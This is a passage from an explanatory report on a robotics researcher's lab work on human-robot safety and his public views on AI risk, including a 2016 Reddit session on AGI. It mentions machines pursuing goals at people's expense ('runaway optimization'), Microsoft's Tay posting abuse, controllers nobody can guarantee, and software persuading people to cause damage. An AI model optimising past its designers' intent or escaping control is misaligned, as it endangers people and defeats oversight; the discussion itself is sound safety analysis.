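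All 20 students said they felt safe, and the two groups gave identical ratings, even though the shared-floor group was closer to the drone on average (3.7 metres against 4.4). So people's sense of safety is a poor guide to how much danger they are in. The students who broke the rule may have been acting sensibly on what they could see. They saw a drone hovering some way off and concluded that the floor was clear, but they couldn't see where it would fly next.

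Designers should expect some people to ignore a coloured floor, so a robot still needs to detect a person in its space and stop or steer away. Chang and colleagues recommend warning people when they leave the permitted path, teaching them the robot's limits, showing live information about what the system is doing, and training them for moments when they don't know what is going on. Eleven students wanted to know more about the robot's intentions, and four wanted a countdown. The sudoku results suggest that giving a reason for the wait would have kept more people off the red squares, but this experiment didn't test that.

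Students who thought the drone was more intelligent looked at it less often, so the researchers suggest that making a robot seem more intelligent could reduce workers' mental load. This conclusion is harder to accept, because someone who rarely checks where a drone is will have less warning when it does something unexpected. But the researchers also recommend training to stop people from overrating the robot.

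### People correcting robots

People also need to be able to correct robots, because reward coaching assumes that the robot already has the true reward function. A robot learning from demonstrations often can't tell which parts of them matter. If it sees somebody carry a cup upright five times, keeping the cup upright could be essential or a coincidence. The lab's *Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration and Skill Repair Using Conceptual Constraints* (2018) presents a method that lets a person resolve this by stating a rule, such as "keep the cup upright", along with the demonstrations. A person can also add a rule to repair a skill the robot has learned badly.

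Luebbers, Connor Brooks, Carl Mueller, Daniel Szafir and Hayes brought this into augmented reality in 2021 with ARC-LfD, a system meant for maintaining a robot's skills over a long period. If someone moves a shelf into the robot's way, for example, a worker should be able to change the constraints instead of teaching the whole skill again. *Asking the Right Questions*, another of the lab's 2021 papers, is about helping people specify the constraints, since they may not think to mention what seems obvious to them.

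Two of the 2025 papers listed by CSAuthors continue this work. *Iteratively Adding Latent Human Knowledge Within Trajectory Optimization Specifications Improves Learning and Task Outcomes* is about trajectory optimisation, in which a computer searches for the best motion within set limits, such as the one that takes the least time. People usually know more about a task than they put into the first specification. According to the title, adding that knowledge in rounds improves both learning and task results.

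The other paper, *CRED: Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, covers roughly the reverse of reward coaching. In active preference learning, a robot works out a person's reward function by choosing questions to ask them, often about which of two behaviours they prefer. Informative questions are hard to find. If a delivery robot offers one route that is both faster and safer than the other, the answer reveals almost nothing about how the person weighs speed against safety. CRED designs the environments for its questions as well as the behaviours in them, so the robot can ask about an imagined street where the faster route is riskier.

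The lab has also used a robotic cane to guide people who can't rely on sight. In a 2022 paper, the cane used touch signals to guide people to a seat, taking into account the social side of choosing where to sit. *ShelfHelp* (2023) extended the cane's use to finding and picking up objects. Because users can't check a screen, the cane has to guide them through touch or sound.

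## What has Hayes said in public about AI risk and robot safety?

Hayes gave most of his recorded opinions on AI risk in 2016, when a Twitter bot he had made as a side project brought him a large audience. He was answering journalists and strangers online, so these opinions are shorter and looser than anything in his papers.

### DeepDrumpf

The bot, DeepDrumpf, imitated Donald Trump, who was then seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Carmichael reports in *How the A.I. Behind Twitter's Odd @DeepDrumpf Is Making Donald Trump Great* that it grew out of a lunchtime conversation among roboticists about methods that learn the structure of sequences, which work on language as well as on many robotics problems. Hayes chose Trump after reading an analysis that put the candidate's speech at a fourth-grade level. He expected simple language to be the easiest to model, according to the March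 announcement of the bot by MIT CSAIL (2016), the computer science laboratory where he worked.

DeepDrumpf was a recurrent neural network, which means that its output at each step feeds into the next. It learned from a few hours of debate and speech transcripts. Given the text so far, it assigned a probability to each character that could come next. A program drew one character according to those probabilities, added it to the text and repeated the process. The probability of a passage of *n* characters is therefore

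P(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) = P(*c*₁) × P(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × … × P(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". After "Make Americ", nearly all the probability falls on "a". At the start of a sentence it is spread over many letters, which is how the bot could produce sentences that Trump had never spoken. Hayes could also steer it by writing the opening himself, such as "Romney is", and letting the network continue.

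Hayes chose every post by hand because nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is funny or threatening. In the November 2016 question session, he said he acted as "a layer between the model and the outside world" because the training data occasionally made the bot produce threats, especially early on, and because humour, which depends on so much knowledge of the world, was hard to automate. By then he was generating about 3,000 characters at a time and choosing at most 140, so less than 5% of the text reached the public. He had also added software that corrected minor spelling mistakes, sometimes swapped names and removed ungrammatical sentences.

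The bot had nearly 28,000 followers by that November, and Hayes used its mock presidential campaign to raise money for Girls Who Code, a charity that teaches girls to program. He told Digital Trends, in *Make America tweet again! Trump twitterbot is running for president*, that Trump's habit of interrupting himself and going off on tangents hid the model's mistakes. When someone asked whether the network had learned irony, Hayes replied that it had no understanding of irony at all.

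### Chatbots that learn from the public

In April 2016 Facebook opened its Messenger service to chatbots, a few weeks after Microsoft had withdrawn its own chatbot, Tay, because users had taught it to post abuse. Hayes didn't think Facebook was taking a big risk. He told *Scientific American* ("Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage") that the company would learn a lot even if the bots failed, and that it had an incentive to make them work properly because it hoped to make money from them.

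He was more critical of Microsoft. He said companies are tempted to collect data from the world at large because it is free and plentiful, but Microsoft wasn't getting the data it wanted and "did nothing to try to figure that out". The criticism is fair, but DeepDrumpf's threats suggest that it covers only part of the problem, because Hayes had picked his own training data and still needed to check the output. A company with millions of users can't have one person read every reply, so it has to automate the judgement that Hayes found too hard to automate.

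### The November 2016 question session

Several Reddit users asked Hayes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human thinking. One asked how humanity should prepare for an AGI that kept improving itself. Hayes said that most of this was philosophy and well outside his expertise, but that he didn't view AGI as a likely outcome or as "a pressing enough concern to actually worry about right now". He thought AGI "in the science fiction sense" was very unlikely, and pointed to the many steps needed before such a system could control anything harmful. He added that many very intelligent people disagreed with him.

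Hayes considered it much more important to prevent "runaway optimization" in systems that already existed or soon would. This happens when a machine pursues its programmed goal at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention. He wanted designers to include penalty terms, which lower a robot's score for dangerous behaviour, so that robots always put human safety ahead of efficiency. A delivery robot, for example, shouldn't hurt someone to save a few seconds.

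Another questioner asked whether anyone could guarantee that a machine smarter than people would obey them. Hayes replied that modern robots "absolutely have the same issues, with possibly disastrous consequences". He said that as statistical methods become more powerful, engineers can quickly lose the ability to inspect a controller and guarantee its output for every input. He gave the example of helicopters that had learned aerobatic tricks. The results were impressive, but it was very hard to guarantee that the controller would behave as intended, or even to specify what it should do.

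Testing gives weaker assurance than people might expect. If a controller passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or three failures a day for a robot making 1,000 deliveries a day. Even that figure assumes the tests resemble real use. Hayes told the Reddit audience that he was working on interpretable machine learning for collaboration. The 2017 policy explanation method was probably part of that work, but it can't guarantee what a robot will do next.

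Hayes also "strongly, strongly" urged people not to describe AI research as an arms race. He didn't explain why, and in some other answers he described the incentives for one. He said it made sense for people to chase AGI if its value was effectively infinite, and that whoever built it might keep it secret and would have no obligation to share it. His objection is more convincing as advice about language, since talk of a race can encourage people to cut corners. He doubted that much could make developers careful beyond describing the dangers and hoping they listened. That seems too pessimistic, because rules and liability can also make companies careful.

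### People who don't cooperate

A service-robot engineer asked whether robots should adapt to any human behaviour or people should have to follow some rules. Hayes thought robots needed to handle uncooperative people, even if only by withdrawing from the task until the person stopped. He said designers could assume that everyone in a factory shared the same goal, although safety still had to come first. In homes and public places, they couldn't assume "any kind of compliance or even basic decency".

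The distinction is useful, but his lab later found that sharing a goal isn't enough. In the 2023 non-compliance study, some participants crossed forbidden parts of the floor without meaning to obstruct the drone. Withdrawing isn't always safe either, since a robot carrying one end of a heavy table can't simply let go. Washington State Magazine (2026) describes human unpredictability as the challenge for robots that share space with people.

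### Are penalty terms enough?

A penalty makes a robot trade safety against speed at a fixed rate, which is weaker than always putting safety first. Suppose a delivery robot chooses the route with the lowest total cost

*T* + *λp*

where *T* is the travel time in seconds, *p* is the probability of injuring someone and *λ* is the penalty. The careful route takes 60 seconds with an injury probability of 0.0001, and the fast one takes 50 seconds with a probability of 0.001. (These figures are invented and far too high for a real robot.) With a penalty of 10,000, the careful route costs 61 and the fast one 60, so the robot takes the fast route and accepts ten times the risk to save ten seconds. With a penalty of 100,000, the costs are 70 and 150, and it takes the careful route. But if the careful route were several minutes slower, even the larger penalty wouldn't be enough.

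A hard limit on risk avoids this trade. The robot first rules out every plan whose risk is too high, then picks the fastest of the rest. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots directed by AI planners, takes a similar approach with written rules. A user's approval can't override a hard safety constraint, and the robot must not act when essential safety evidence is missing. It must also look for a safer way to do the job before refusing.

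However, neither a penalty nor a limit works if the robot doesn't recognise the danger. In a kitchen scene from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely leading AI models control robots, a person asks a robot arm to switch off a hob and then put a can of flammable compressed gas down in front of it. A microwave and a pan take up the worktop on either side, so the obvious free spot is the hob. If the robot hesitates, the person insists that the hob is off now and cools quickly. A penalty for putting flammable things on a lit hob would miss this case, so the benchmark's rule has to state that a hob still counts as a source of heat just after it has been switched off.

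The right rule also depends on where the robot works. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in a simulated lunar habitat and a simulated household, which had "different definitions of safety". The researchers trained a separate model to choose precautions in each setting. A designer who writes one list of penalties for every robot is therefore likely to leave gaps.

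A robot's planner can't prevent every danger. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of a park-cleaning robot with a target speed of 0.3 metres per second when driving itself. Under remote control, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A penalty in its route planner wouldn't have helped, because a person was driving. The robot needed a speed limit that applied in both modes, in addition to its safety-rated bumper.

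Hayes was answering a question about AGI in a few lines, so it would be unfair to treat penalty terms as his whole plan for robot safety. His point about priorities is sound, but his remark that a controller's behaviour is hard to specify also applies to the penalties, since somebody has to specify them.

### Does the case against distant risk hold up?

Hayes could believe without contradiction that control was already a problem and that AGI wasn't worth worrying about. If AGI is very unlikely, a researcher with limited time does more good by making today's robots safe, and some of that work would also help with later systems.

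Hayes said that control is hard because engineers lose the ability to guarantee behaviour as their methods become more powerful. If that is right, an AGI would probably be harder to control than a helicopter, and his reassurance depends almost entirely on AGI being unlikely or unable to reach anything dangerous. Someone who thought AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving could accept everything Hayes said about robots and still conclude that the more distant problem of controlling AGI deserved serious work too.

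His remark about the many steps before such a system could control anything harmful is also hard to reconcile with what he said two years later, in the 2019 interview with Circadence. He said people had been quick to put computers into nearly every part of life, often without safeguarding them properly or checking that they would work reliably under attack, and he called the result a debt. He also warned that trusted people could accidentally cause harm through actions that looked harmless. He was talking about cybersecurity, but poorly protected systems leave fewer steps between a capable AI and something it could damage.

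The forecast has held up poorly on an ordinary reading of "general". By late 2026 a single AI model could hold a conversation, write software and, as in *SayDo*, control a robot arm. That doesn't prove Hayes wrong, because he gave no date and was talking about AGI in the science fiction sense. He didn't define the phrase, but the question he was answering imagined a machine that improved itself without limit. It is still unknown whether anyone will build one. But current models make it much harder to defend the view that general AI is too remote to worry about, and a very capable system can pose risks without being like the ones in films.

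Hayes also said that robots had a hard time handling objects and getting around, while people were experts at both, so even a machine that made all human thinking unnecessary would still have difficult problems to solve. This claim has held up better. In November 2026, Robohub carried news that a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, had listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the field's open grand challenges. Still, these physical limits offer only limited protection, because software can do damage through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it.

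### Collaboration or full autonomy?

In the 2019 podcast interview with Nash, Hayes discussed why collaboration is sometimes better than full autonomy, and how shared models and safety could help people adopt collaborative robots. A few months later, he argued in *Explainable AI for Establishing Shared Expectations During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) that these robots would be particularly useful where modern automation is ineffective or can't be used. On this view, a robot that can't yet do a whole job can still do useful work by collaborating with people.

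Hayes told Circadence he was most excited when an expert and a computer together beat the computer alone at chess, because this suggested that the program hadn't captured everything about the game. But that advantage lasts only as long as the person can add something the program lacks. Chess programs are now so far ahead of people that a human partner probably adds very little. The case for collaboration is stronger in a workshop or a home, where people are still better with their hands and have information about the job that the robot hasn't been given. People may also want a say in what happens in their own homes, even when a robot can do the job better.

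### Public statements since 2023

Hayes appears to have made no public statement on large language models, AGI or AI regulation from 2023 to 2026, though he may have signed an open letter or given his views at an event that left no published record. His most recent traceable talk on robot safety, listed in Talking Robotics' *Past Talks*, was "Multimodal Planning and Communication for Human-Robot Interaction that is Safe and Collaborative" on 8 March 2023. In the abstract, he argued that human-robot teams often require good communication because autonomous systems make decisions in ways people can't see. That continues his 2016 concern about controllers nobody can inspect, but it doesn't show whether he still thinks AGI is unlikely. His answers on that subject are ten years old, so they can't be taken as his current view.
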